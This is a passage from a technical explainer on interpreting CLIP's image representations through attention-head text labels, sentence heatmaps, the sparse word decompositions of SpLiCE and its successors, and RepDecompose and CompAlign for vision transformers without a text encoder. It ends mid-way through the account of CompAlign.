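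Finally, a list of top texts doesn't show how much each one explains. "Red" explained 90% in the example, but the variance of real heads is spread over many more directions. Basile and colleagues found that in the late layers of large vision transformers, the first principal component explains only around 10% of a head's variance on average. No single direction can explain more variance than the first principal component, so the top text for a typical late head probably explains no more than about a tenth of the head's variance.

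### Testing the texts against words and random directions

The quality of the labels depends on the pool of sentences they are drawn from. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general descriptions of images, each naming a single characteristic. After looking at the first results, they asked for more sentences about the kinds of characteristics that had appeared, such as colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

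This second step makes sense, because a head can only get a label that is in the pool. But it also makes some heads look neater than others. A head that responds to colour has many colour sentences to match, while one that responds to something nobody thought of just gets the nearest sentences. The pool also contained some garbled text, and the string "Intrica wood carvingte" was the top text for two heads.

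To check that the texts capture what the heads contribute, the team tried to rebuild CLIP's image vector from those texts. They replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto that head's chosen texts, replaced all the other terms with their averages, and measured ImageNet accuracy again. With 60 texts per head, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the full model. The projection accounts for only part of this 2.48-point drop, since replacing the MLP terms with their averages lowers accuracy by 1.13 points by itself.

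The 72.77% figure is weaker evidence for the texts than it seems. Gandelsman and colleagues describe the result as compressing a 768-dimensional head output into 60 dimensions interpretable through text, but a head's outputs fill only about 64 of those 768 dimensions. As Basile and colleagues explain, a head first computes its output in a much smaller space, and a linear map then places it in the residual stream. In ViT-L/14, the class token's 1,024 entries are shared among 16 heads, which leaves 64 for each. Sixty different texts therefore cover nearly all of the space a head uses, and almost any 60 directions within that space would preserve most of its output.

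The comparison between pools is more informative, because it gives every pool the same number of directions. The team ran TextSpan with the 3,498 ChatGPT sentences replaced by the 3,498 most common English words, and then by 3,498 random vectors. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than both alternatives at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 directions per head. The directions in which head outputs vary are therefore closer to the vectors of sentences about images than to arbitrary directions.

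The team built a larger pool of texts by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class that would fit almost any photo of that class, without naming it. This produced 28,767 different sentences. With few texts per head, the larger pool gave higher accuracy than the general one, but at 60 texts the two were about equal. This would be expected if 60 texts from either pool nearly fill the available space. The first few texts therefore matter most, which are also the ones people read when they name a head.

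### Heads for colour, shape, number and place

The lists for some heads have an obvious theme. The table gives examples from ViT-L/14, with layers and heads numbered from 0, so layer 23 is the last.

| Head | Theme | Some of its top five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
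| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3", "The number fifteen" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Place | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter X" |
| Layer 22, head 9 | None obvious | "A photo of food", "Hands in an embrace", "Futuristic technology display" |

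CLIP's training task rewards only the match between the whole image vector and the whole caption vector, so its heads came to specialise, one in colour and another in shape, without being trained to do so. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work by Basile and colleagues also reports heads in late layers that respond to letters.

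Several heads can share a property. In the full lists for the 64 heads, at least five heads have mostly colour texts, and four have only countries, regions and other named places in their top five. Someone who wants to remove colour from CLIP's image vector therefore has to find several heads. A single head's name can also cover different kinds of image. The "counting" head's list includes some sentences about how many people or things are in a photo and others about pictures of numerals, which look quite different.

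Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels against images in two ways. They took a head's top text and found the images for which the head's output matched that text best. The images fitted the text in the examples they chose, and in most cases for three heads picked at random. The other check doesn't use text at all. For two images $I$ and $I'$, they computed

$$\langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\; c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I')\rangle,$$

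which measures how similar the images are according to one head alone. They then searched for the images most similar to a given photo. For the same photo, a colour head returned images of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned images with two objects. This is good support for the labels, since the sentence pool had no influence on the search, but people judged the results by eye and the team published only a limited number of examples. As a practical test, the team also removed the heads labelled with places and made CLIP less dependent on the backgrounds of bird photos.

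Many heads have no clear theme. The top five texts for layer 21, head 4 concern dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Mixed lists are especially common in layer 20, the earliest of the four, although the five texts for head 4 in that layer are all about people and numbers of subjects. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, it may correspond to one that no sentence in the pool describes, or it may work with other heads so that their outputs make sense only when combined.

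*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025), which extends the approach to CLIP's convolutional image encoders, offers a simpler reason. These encoders end in a single attention layer, and the paper points out that there are few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head has to encode several. The same reasoning applies to vision transformers. If 64 heads carry most of what CLIP can express about an image, it would be surprising if each stood for only one thing. On this view, a head such as "colour" is unusual, because colours form a natural family that one word can sum up.

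A person also decides what the family is. TextSpan returns a list, which the researchers read and labelled "colour" or "shape". *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates this step for six CLIP models by giving ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and having it label the rest. Later researchers also devised scores for how coherent a head's texts are.

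### Heatmaps for any sentence

The same 98,688 vectors can show where in a photo a match with a sentence comes from. Instead of adding over positions, one adds over layers and heads to get $c_{\text{token}}^{i}$ for each patch, and takes its dot product with the vector for a sentence $t$:

$$\text{heat}_i(t) = \langle c_{\text{token}}^{i}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle.$$

In ViT-L/14 this gives a 16 by 16 grid of scores, which one can enlarge and lay over the photo. Position 0 is not in the grid, but the ablations showed that leaving it out has little effect.

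These heatmaps work for any sentence that CLIP's text encoder can handle, while older heatmap methods for classifiers usually explain one of the classifier's classes. Two sentences can also be compared by subtracting the second sentence's heatmap from the first's. The result shows which regions make the photo more like the first sentence than the second. In the examples that Gandelsman and colleagues show, these regions match what the sentences describe.

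One can also draw a heatmap for a single head and one of its texts. For a photo with the Eiffel Tower, the text that best matched the output of one place head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most. In another example, regions with triangles contributed most of the value along a shape head's "isosceles triangle" direction. These heatmaps help check TextSpan's labels, since they can show whether a label matches the right part of the photo or only fits the photo as a whole.

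The heatmaps are meaningful only if the late tokens still mostly describe their own locations. By layer 20, each patch's token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, mixed in by the preceding 20 attention blocks. If the mixing were thorough, a high score at one position could reflect an object on the other side of the photo.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by using the heatmaps to separate objects from their backgrounds. They followed a procedure from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which uses 4,276 ImageNet images from 445 categories with hand-drawn outlines of the main object. For each image, they computed the heatmap for a sentence naming the correct class. They subtracted the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes to remove patterns that appear regardless of the sentence, then marked every position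 above a threshold as part of the object.

Three measures compare the result with the outline. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels correctly classified as inside or outside the outline. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) averages the overlap measure that Network Dissection used for neurons. Mean average precision (mAP) scores the heatmap without fixing a threshold. The table compares the patch heatmaps with the strongest of the older methods, all applied to CLIP.

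| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch heatmaps | 75.21 | 54.50 | 81.61 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 69.21 | 47.47 | 78.29 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 | 70.30 |
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 | 76.05 |

The patch heatmaps beat the older methods on every measure, and their mIoU is 7 points higher than that of the best one. They don't need gradients, unlike GradCAM and the method of Chefer and colleagues. The comparison with raw attention is perhaps the most instructive, because attention weights show how heavily a head draws on a position but not what it takes from there. Multiplying the weights by the tokens and the matrices, then comparing the result with a sentence, adds that information and raises the score by about 11 points.

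The lead applies to CLIP, not to heatmaps in general. Chefer and colleagues had reported an mIoU of 61.95 for their own method on a Base-size vision transformer trained as an ordinary classifier, 14 points more than it achieved on CLIP. *ConceptAttention* (2025) lists the patch heatmaps' 54.50 below that 61.95 and labels both as CLIP results, but its figures for several older methods match those that Chefer and colleagues published for the ordinary classifier. Readers of that table could wrongly conclude that the patch heatmaps do worse than older methods on the same model.

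Newer methods have scored higher than the patch heatmaps. *ConceptAttention* draws its heatmaps from Flux, a model that generates images from text, and reaches an mIoU of 71.04 on the same images. On photos with several kinds of object, where the method has to assign each patch to the right one, it scores 51.39 against 38.10 for the patch heatmaps. In a separate ImageNet test, *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured 57.14 for the patch heatmaps and 60.22 for a newer method that also works on CLIP without retraining it.

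Segmentation is also an imperfect test of how well these heatmaps explain CLIP's output. When Gandelsman and colleagues returned to them in 2024, the heatmaps scored 58.1 on a smaller CLIP model with coarser patches, but tended to highlight the distinctive parts of an object and miss the rest. That counts as an error in segmentation, but it may be a correct explanation of CLIP's output, because the score for "dog" could come mostly from the dog's face. In that case, a heatmap that covered the whole dog would get a better segmentation score but explain the match less accurately.

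## Writing an image vector as a short list of words, 2024

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, describes the final vector of a single photo, whereas TextSpan describes one attention head across thousands of photos. SpLiCE splits the vector by meaning into a weighted sum of words, such as 0.3 × "dog" plus 0.2 × "beach", but doesn't show which head or layer contributed each word. Because it needs only the final vector, it also works on CLIP's convolutional image encoders. It requires no training or labelled images.

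### The optimisation problem

Let $z$ be the photo's vector and $C$ a matrix with one column for each word in a fixed vocabulary. SpLiCE looks for weights $w$, none of them negative, that solve

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert w\rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle z,\, \sigma(Cw)\rangle \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ rescales a vector to length 1. The term $\lVert w\rVert_0$ counts the words with a weight above zero. The problem therefore asks for the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in nearly the same direction as the photo's vector, and $\epsilon$ sets how near.

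Instead of choosing words greedily, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, Bhalla and colleagues change the problem into one that a standard solver can handle:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ \lVert Cw - z\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

SpLiCE replaces the count of words with the sum of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert_1$, and cosine similarity with squared distance. The two measures of similarity are interchangeable for vectors of length 1, because $\lVert x-y\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\langle x,y\rangle$. SpLiCE lets $Cw$ have any length, which makes the problem convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. A larger penalty $\lambda$ gives a shorter list of words. The penalty also shrinks the weights towards zero, which leaves $Cw$ too short, so SpLiCE rescales it afterwards.

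### The vocabulary and the limits on the weights

The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, after filtering out sexually explicit content. An earlier version had only single words, and Bhalla and colleagues gave "butter chicken" as an example of what it couldn't express. With a large general vocabulary, users don't have to guess which concepts matter for their task, and each explanation stays short because the number of words it can use is limited. The source of the words seems to matter little. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of small photos in 100 classes, 10,000 words from a different set of captions gave almost the same results. Cutting either vocabulary to 5,000 words lowered accuracy.

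Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 words per image, which stays under the 32-concept limit for readable explanations. They rule out negative weights because these are hard to interpret. A negative weight on "hot" would point away from hot things without pointing towards cold ones, because CLIP doesn't give words with opposite meanings opposite vectors. For 71 pairs of opposites, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, or 0.14 after centring, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would score −1. A word and the same word with "not" in front scored 0.87, or 0.61 after centring.

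### Centring the vectors

The modality gap is a serious obstacle to a method like this because a sum of word vectors with positive weights stays in the text region and can't reach the image vectors.

SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector $\mu_{\text{img}}$ from the photo's vector and the average vocabulary vector $\mu_{\text{con}}$ from each word's vector, then rescales all of them to length 1:

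$$z = \sigma(z^{\text{img}} - \mu_{\text{img}}), \qquad C_j = \sigma(g(\text{word}_j) - \mu_{\text{con}}),$$

where $g$ is the text encoder. To turn a list of words back into an image vector, it adds the image average again: $\hat z^{\text{img}} = \sigma(Cw + \mu_{\text{img}})$.

Subtracting the average image vector would be a mistake if it carried useful content. Bhalla and colleagues checked this by decomposing the average, and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which describe photos in general rather than a particular scene. But they computed the average on MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday photos. If the same average were used for X-rays, the features all X-rays share would remain in every vector and take up places on every list. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026), which applies SpLiCE to models that turn map coordinates into vectors, uses the average of the location vectors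 instead.

### One photo worked by hand

In this invented example, a photo shows a dog on a beach, the vocabulary has five words, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. After centring, the vectors for "puppy" and "dog" have a dot product of 0.9, and all other pairs of word vectors are at right angles.

| Word | Dot product with the photo | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| puppy | 0.45 | 0 |
| beach | 0.40 | 0.20 |
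| sunset | 0.10 | 0 |
| snow | −0.30 | 0 |

For a word at right angles to the others, the best weight is its dot product minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. "Beach" gets 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, while "sunset" and "snow" get zero. "Puppy" matches the photo better than "beach" does, but "dog" already accounts for most of that match. After subtracting 0.30 × "dog", the dot product of "puppy" with what remains is 0.45 − 0.27 = 0.18. This is below $\lambda$, so adding "puppy" would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the distance.

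The result is 0.3 × "dog" + 0.2 × "beach". Its cosine similarity with the photo's vector is 0.64, partly because the photo's vector also has a component of length 0.7 at right angles to all five words. But a classifier choosing between "dog", "beach" and "snow" still outputs "dog". The scores were 0.50, 0.40 and −0.30 for the photo's vector, and are 0.83, 0.55 and 0 for the rescaled result.

### When such a list exists

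Bhalla and colleagues prove that a photo's vector is exactly a sparse, non-negative sum of word vectors if four conditions hold:

1. Each image involves only a few of all possible concepts.
2. CLIP's encoders ignore everything that isn't a concept, such as camera angle or sentence structure, and are linear in the concepts. Doubling the amount of a concept doubles its share of the vector.
3. An image and a text with the same concepts get the same vector.
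4. Each basic concept corresponds to a single word.

In the proof, $\omega_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the image. By linearity, the image vector is $\sum_i \omega_i c_i^{\text{img}}$, where $c_i^{\text{img}}$ is the vector for an image of concept $i$ alone. Images and texts with the same concepts get the same vector, so the matching word's vector can replace each $c_i^{\text{img}}$. The weights are then the amounts $\omega_i$, which are never negative and mostly zero.

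The theorem shows that a correct list exists, but not that SpLiCE finds it. Bhalla and colleagues mainly used a model whose vectors have 512 dimensions. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, many different combinations add up to the same vector, and the solver returns the one with the lowest penalty.

To test linearity, Bhalla and colleagues put two images in opposite quarters of a blank one and computed the vector of the combined picture. They then found the two weights that best reconstructed this vector from those of the separate images. Perfect averaging would give weights of 0.5 and 0.5. On ImageNet the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, and the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual vectors averaged 0.76. For pairs of captions, the similarity was 0.88.

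The weights look good, but a cosine similarity of 0.76 means that the two images account for only 0.76² ≈ 58% of the combined vector's squared length. Some of the rest may come from the blank areas and the smaller size of the images, which would make CLIP look less linear than it is. The test is also biased in the other direction, because all CLIP image vectors have a large part in common and the test seems to have used them without centring. For example, if any two unrelated photos had a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding two of them with weights of 0.33 each would "rebuild" a third with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Without such a baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 0.76 reflects linearity.

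Raw CLIP vectors don't meet the requirement that image and text vectors be equal, and centring only partly fixes this. Even after centring, MSCOCO photos and their own captions are less similar on average than a word and its negation, which have a similarity of 0.61. Captions leave things out, so a perfect match was never likely, but the two sets of vectors clearly differ by more than a shift. SpLiCE is best understood as an approximation whose usefulness has to be shown in tests, while the theorem explains why it might work.

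### How much a short list keeps

The main test replaces each image vector with a vector rebuilt from its list of words, then measures zero-shot accuracy again. The table gives results from Bhalla and colleagues for lists of 20 to 35 words and lists of 512 words.

| Dataset | Words per image | Full CLIP vector | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 20–35 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 20–35 | 67% | 66% |
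| STL10 | 20–35 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 20–35 | 92% | 83% |
| CIFAR100 | 512 | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| MIT States | 512 | 46.9% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 512 | 55.2% | 55.2% |

Very short lists can be enough for some tasks. A classifier trained on full CLIP vectors from CIFAR100 scored 97% on the original vectors, 97% on vectors rebuilt from 117 words, and 96% on vectors rebuilt from three. Because these scores are so close, the test doesn't show much about what longer lists add.

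ImageNet is harder to classify with few words per image because many of its classes are animal breeds, such as "Boston bull", that a few common words can't identify. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. Recall in finding the right photo for a caption also fell by around 15% with about 50 words per image.

The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original vectors is much less impressive than the accuracy. A dictionary learned from images, with no words attached, rebuilds the vectors more closely but classifies worse at these list lengths. Accuracy can be high despite low similarity because a classifier compares the photo with a handful of captions and uses only the part of the vector that separates them. In the worked example, the component of length 0.7 at right angles to all the words greatly lowers the cosine similarity but does not affect the classification.

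SpLiCE discards some differences in meaning, not just non-semantic information such as lighting or camera angle. In the example, "sunset" and "snow" scored 0.10 and −0.30 before the decomposition and 0 after it, because neither word made the list. The difference between two similar dog breeds should disappear in the same way. ImageNet accuracy recovers fully with a 512-word list, which suggests that much of the lost information can be put into words. But that list has as many entries as the vector it explains, so it's no easier to read.

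Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) found larger losses when they retested SpLiCE in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. SpLiCE scored 42.91% on ImageNet, against 61.92% for the CLIP model they used. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photos, the full CLIP vectors ranked a correct caption first for 67.17% of images and the SpLiCE vectors for 36.43%. Captions often differ in details such as who is doing what to whom, and a list of words can't record this, since "man", "dog" and "bite" make the same list whether the man or the dog is biting.

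### What the lists reveal about datasets

Averaging the lists over a whole class is useful for finding unexpected patterns, even though the list for one photo may be wrong in places. In CIFAR100's "woman" class, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the photos by hand and confirmed the pattern in at least 70 of the 600 images of women. A classifier trained on this dataset could learn to treat swimwear as evidence that a person is a woman. Usually, someone would have had to suspect this pattern first and label the clothing to find it.

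The method also recovers patterns known in advance. In the training photos of the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear on land backgrounds by design. The average weight on "bamboo" in those photos was 0.0196 for land birds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test photos, where the backgrounds are balanced, the weights were 0.010 and 0.008. In a collection of car photos from 1991 to 2012, the weights on "convertible" and "yellow" roughly followed the actual shares of convertibles and yellow cars from year to year.

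These audits need a manual check because the words describe CLIP's vector, not the photo itself. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept in ImageNet's "kimono" class, yet every photo in the class showed a real person. CLIP apparently associates kimonos with dolls, and without a manual check, someone could wrongly conclude that the class contains photos of dolls.

The same distinction limits what user studies can show, because people can judge whether words fit a photo but can't see what else the vector contains. In Bhalla and colleagues' study, participants rated SpLiCE's explanations as relevant to the model's predictions and more informative than those of earlier methods.

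Peirone and colleagues compared SpLiCE with human judgement more indirectly, by using its word weights to predict how similar people would find two videos. For the main objects in the videos, SpLiCE's weights had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 for the original model. For the main subjects, the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for the original model. SpLiCE's lists consist mostly of nouns, which may be why they do best on objects.

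### Criticisms and successors

Several later papers criticize the fixed vocabulary. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of any method that uses one. If the word vectors miss the true concept directions by at least $\delta$, the reconstruction error is at least $\delta$ times a factor that depends on how strongly the concepts vary in the data. The bound is correct but probably has little relevance to SpLiCE. The bound allows any combination of words, with negative weights and no limit on length, and SpLiCE's 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, which would make $\delta$ zero. SpLiCE loses information mainly because it allows only a few words with positive weights, and the theorem doesn't account for either restriction.

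Their alternative is to learn directions from the image vectors and name them afterwards. The method finds the main directions of variation, then rotates them so that each photo depends strongly on only a few. With similar numbers of concepts, the rebuilt vectors are closer to the originals than SpLiCE's. The names can be less convincing. One direction was matched with four sentences about butterflies feeding, but another was matched with sentences about drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. These have a shape in common, but none of the sentences mentions it. SpLiCE doesn't have this problem because each of its directions is defined by a word.

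Zhao and colleagues also worry that a decomposition can give plausible names to noise. SpLiCE could do this, since it can produce a list of words for almost any vector. Using a statistical test, they found preferred directions in CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photos but none in its vectors for images of random noise. This suggests that there is real structure to describe, though it doesn't show that words are the right way to describe it.

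Peirone and colleagues object that SpLiCE solves a separate problem for every image, so similar images can get quite different words. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the kind of activity in a video from its word weights. The classifiers were more accurate with SpLiCE's weights than with those from their own method, GRACE (86.1 against 72.5), but used 633 words rather than 28.5. SpLiCE's lists therefore contain plenty of information about the activity, but spread over many words.

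GRACE trains one model for all images. A small network decides how much each word's similarity to the image should count, and the resulting mixture of word vectors then goes through a learned rotation into the region of the image vectors. The training doesn't demand an exact copy of each vector. It requires that each rebuilt vector be closest to its own original, and that the similarities between images stay the same:

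$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{i} -\log\frac{e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}} + \lVert \tilde Z\tilde Z^{\top} - ZZ^{\top}\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\tilde z_i$ is the rebuilt vector for image $i$, and $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ contain all the original and rebuilt vectors in a batch. GRACE reached 48.04% on ImageNet and ranked a correct caption first for 48.48% of Flickr30k images. Both results are better than SpLiCE's and well below CLIP's. The ImageNet comparison with SpLiCE favours GRACE because GRACE was trained on ImageNet with words from ImageNet captions, while SpLiCE used its general vocabulary. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* trains a model to replace CLIP's vectors with weighted sums of concepts visible in the image. In the same retest, it scored 50.77% on ImageNet, slightly better than GRACE, but it relies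 on a separate captioning model to find the concepts.

Other work explains the classifier's answer instead of the whole vector. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns a concept space for both images and class names and lists the ten concepts that contribute most to a prediction. For photos of indigo buntings, the concept "a blue-gray body" matched the region containing the bird. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE's procedure to compare text vectors before and after training tunes a prompt's wording, and *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses SpLiCE's centring to describe directions in CLIP's weights.

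### Word lists and learned dictionaries as cones

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, put word lists and learned dictionaries into one geometric picture. For a dictionary $D$ with one concept vector in each row, they define

$$\mathcal{C}_D = \{\, v : v = \alpha^{\top} D,\ \alpha \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The vectors that the dictionary can build with non-negative weights form a cone. With two concepts, this is the wedge between their vectors, and with more it is a many-sided cone. SpLiCE, sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models all describe an image by its position in such a cone, and they differ mainly in how they choose the concept vectors. SpLiCE takes word vectors from the text encoder. A sparse autoencoder learns its vectors from data, and a concept bottleneck model, which classifies images through a layer of human-chosen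 concepts, learns them from labels.

This makes it possible to test whether one dictionary contains the concepts of another. Rocchi and colleagues took concept directions from a trained bottleneck model and measured how much of them a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could rebuild, which they call coverage. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.01, while an untrained one with random directions had 0.91. Random directions are so spread out that their cone contains almost everything. The trained autoencoder did better on a measure of how well its activations predicted those of the bottleneck model, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.20 for the untrained one.

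Rocchi and colleagues didn't run this test on SpLiCE's vocabulary, but the lesson still applies that a dictionary's ability to rebuild a vector is weak evidence that its entries are the right concepts. The evidence for SpLiCE is stronger, because zero-shot accuracy was much lower when Bhalla and colleagues replaced the words with 10,000 random directions.

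## Vision transformers without a text encoder, 2024

TextSpan and SpLiCE both depend on CLIP's text encoder. Most vision transformers learn from images alone or from images with class labels, so they have no text encoder. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extended the head-by-head approach to five of these models.

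| Model | Training | Design |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | ImageNet photos with class labels | Much like CLIP's image encoder |
| DINO | ImageNet photos without labels | Much like CLIP's image encoder |
| DINOv2 | 142 million photos without labels | Much like CLIP's image encoder |
| Swin | ImageNet photos with class labels | Attention within small windows, with neighbouring patches merged between stages |
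| MaxViT | ImageNet photos with class labels | Attention within blocks and across a grid, alternating with convolutions |

DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning they learn from the photos themselves, for example by giving similar vectors to different crops of the same photo.

Besides lacking a text encoder, Swin and MaxViT pass a head's output through extra steps, such as merging and averaging tokens, before it reaches the final vector. The formula that Gandelsman and colleagues derived for CLIP doesn't cover these steps.

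### One linear map into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had already found a way to compare a model's final vector with words. They ran the same ImageNet photos through the model and through CLIP's image encoder, then fitted a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$ that predict the CLIP vector from the model's own:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert W^{\top} f(x) + b - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

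Here $f(x)$ is the model's vector for photo $x$. After this step, CLIP's text encoder can be used to describe the vector in words. Fitting the map needs no labels, and about a fifth of ImageNet's training photos was enough. Moayeri and colleagues chose a linear map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the vectors.

They tested the map with zero-shot classification. Self-supervised vision transformers sorted photos into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy, although they were trained without class labels. The models did much worse on digits, and most were barely better than chance. Most of them beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test had only 11 images, one plain patch for each colour, so a single mistake lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points.

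The map also works on some vectors that don't come from a photo, which matters for decomposition because a head's contribution isn't the vector of a whole photo either. An ImageNet classifier stores one vector for each class. Moayeri and colleagues translated these vectors into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each into a single word. Human raters judged the word relevant to the class for 92% to 95% of classes in three models, including a Swin and a DINO.

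Because the map is linear, it can also translate each component's contribution on its own. Balasubramanian and colleagues used a single map for all components as a baseline and found that a separate map for each component worked better.

### RepDecompose

Before translating anything, one has to find the contributions. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated this with an algorithm called RepDecompose, so that nobody has to derive a new formula for each design. When a program runs a neural network, it can record every operation in a computational graph, which shows which results each operation used. RepDecompose starts at the final vector and walks backwards through this graph. In a simple model with a class token, it works as follows:

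1. It meets the final layer normalisation, which it treats as linear by holding the mean and standard deviation fixed, as Gandelsman and colleagues did.
2. It meets an addition, where the last MLP block's output joins the running sum, and follows both branches.
3. On the MLP branch, it goes back through the block's last matrix and meets the block's non-linear function. It stops there, so the MLP block counts as one contribution.
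4. On the other branch, it meets another addition, where the attention block's output joins the earlier running sum.
5. On the attention branch, it goes back through the output matrix and reaches the point where the model joins the heads' outputs end to end. It separates them by giving each head its own vector, with zeros in the other heads' places.
6. Within each head, it meets the weighted average over tokens. It takes the attention weights as given and splits the average into one term for each token.
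7. It stops at the input to the attention block, where the researchers have cut the graph.

The algorithm then takes each piece separately and applies every linear operation it encountered. It divides constants, such as the bias added after a matrix multiplication, equally among the pieces, so that the pieces add up to the final vector.

Here is an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. The MLP's last matrix doubles its input. Two heads output one number each, 3 and 1, and the attention block's output matrix swaps the two coordinates. The final normalisation halves its input.

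| Piece | Where the walk stops | Added to the running sum | Contribution to the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Head A | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) |
| Head B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Earlier running sum | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total | | (4, 8) | (2, 4) |

Averaging tokens and merging patches are also sums followed by linear steps, so the same procedure handles them. If a model outputs the average of 49 tokens, each token contributes 1/49 of its value. RepDecompose does not split MaxViT's convolutional blocks, though some of them might be splittable.

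Cutting the graph in step 7 limits the result to direct effects. Without the cut, the algorithm would continue into earlier layers and return terms for what one component contributes through another. The number of these indirect terms grows very quickly, so Balasubramanian and colleagues left them for future work. They also labelled only the later components and combined everything before them into one vector. This left 65 heads and MLP blocks to label in DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, 134 components in Swin and 156 in MaxViT.

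### CompAlign and its theorem

The second algorithm, CompAlign, learns a separate linear map $f_i$ into CLIP's space for each contribution $c_i$. The mapped contributions should add up to a vector that points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the photo. That requirement alone doesn't determine the maps, because many different sets of maps give the same total.

Suppose two heads each add a "dog" vector of length 1 to photos of dogs, and CLIP's vector has a "dog" part of length 2. The maps could leave both contributions as they are (1 + 1), double one and delete the other (2 + 0), or triple one and reverse the other (3 − 1). All three fit CLIP equally well, but the last would make the second head appear to reduce the "dog" part when it actually adds to it.

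Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore want the maps to preserve what matters most in each contribution. If a head's output varies more with shape than with texture, the same should be true after translation. They state this as two conditions:

1. Within a component, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_i(v)\rVert$.
2. Between components, if $\lVert u\rVert \le \lVert v\rVert$, then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert \le \lVert f_j(v)\rVert$.

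If one vector is no longer than another, its translation must be no longer than the other's, even when different maps translate them. Two vectors $u$ and $v$ of the same length are each no longer than the other, so their translations must also have the same length. A linear map that gives vectors of equal length translations of equal length must scale every vector's length by the same factor, so $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert = c_i\lVert u\rVert$. Applying the second condition to the same vector under two maps, in both orders, gives $c_i = c_j$, so all the maps share one factor, $c$.

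Lengths also determine dot products, because

$$u^{\top}v = \tfrac14\left(\lVert u+v\rVert^2 - \lVert u-v\rVert^2\right).$$

A map that multiplies all lengths by $c$ therefore multiplies all dot products by $c^2$, which means that

$$f_i^{\top} f_i = c^2 I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each map is a rotation or reflection followed by a uniform rescaling. It can turn a contribution to face a new direction, but it can't stretch shape and shrink texture.

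CompAlign encourages this property through a penalty:

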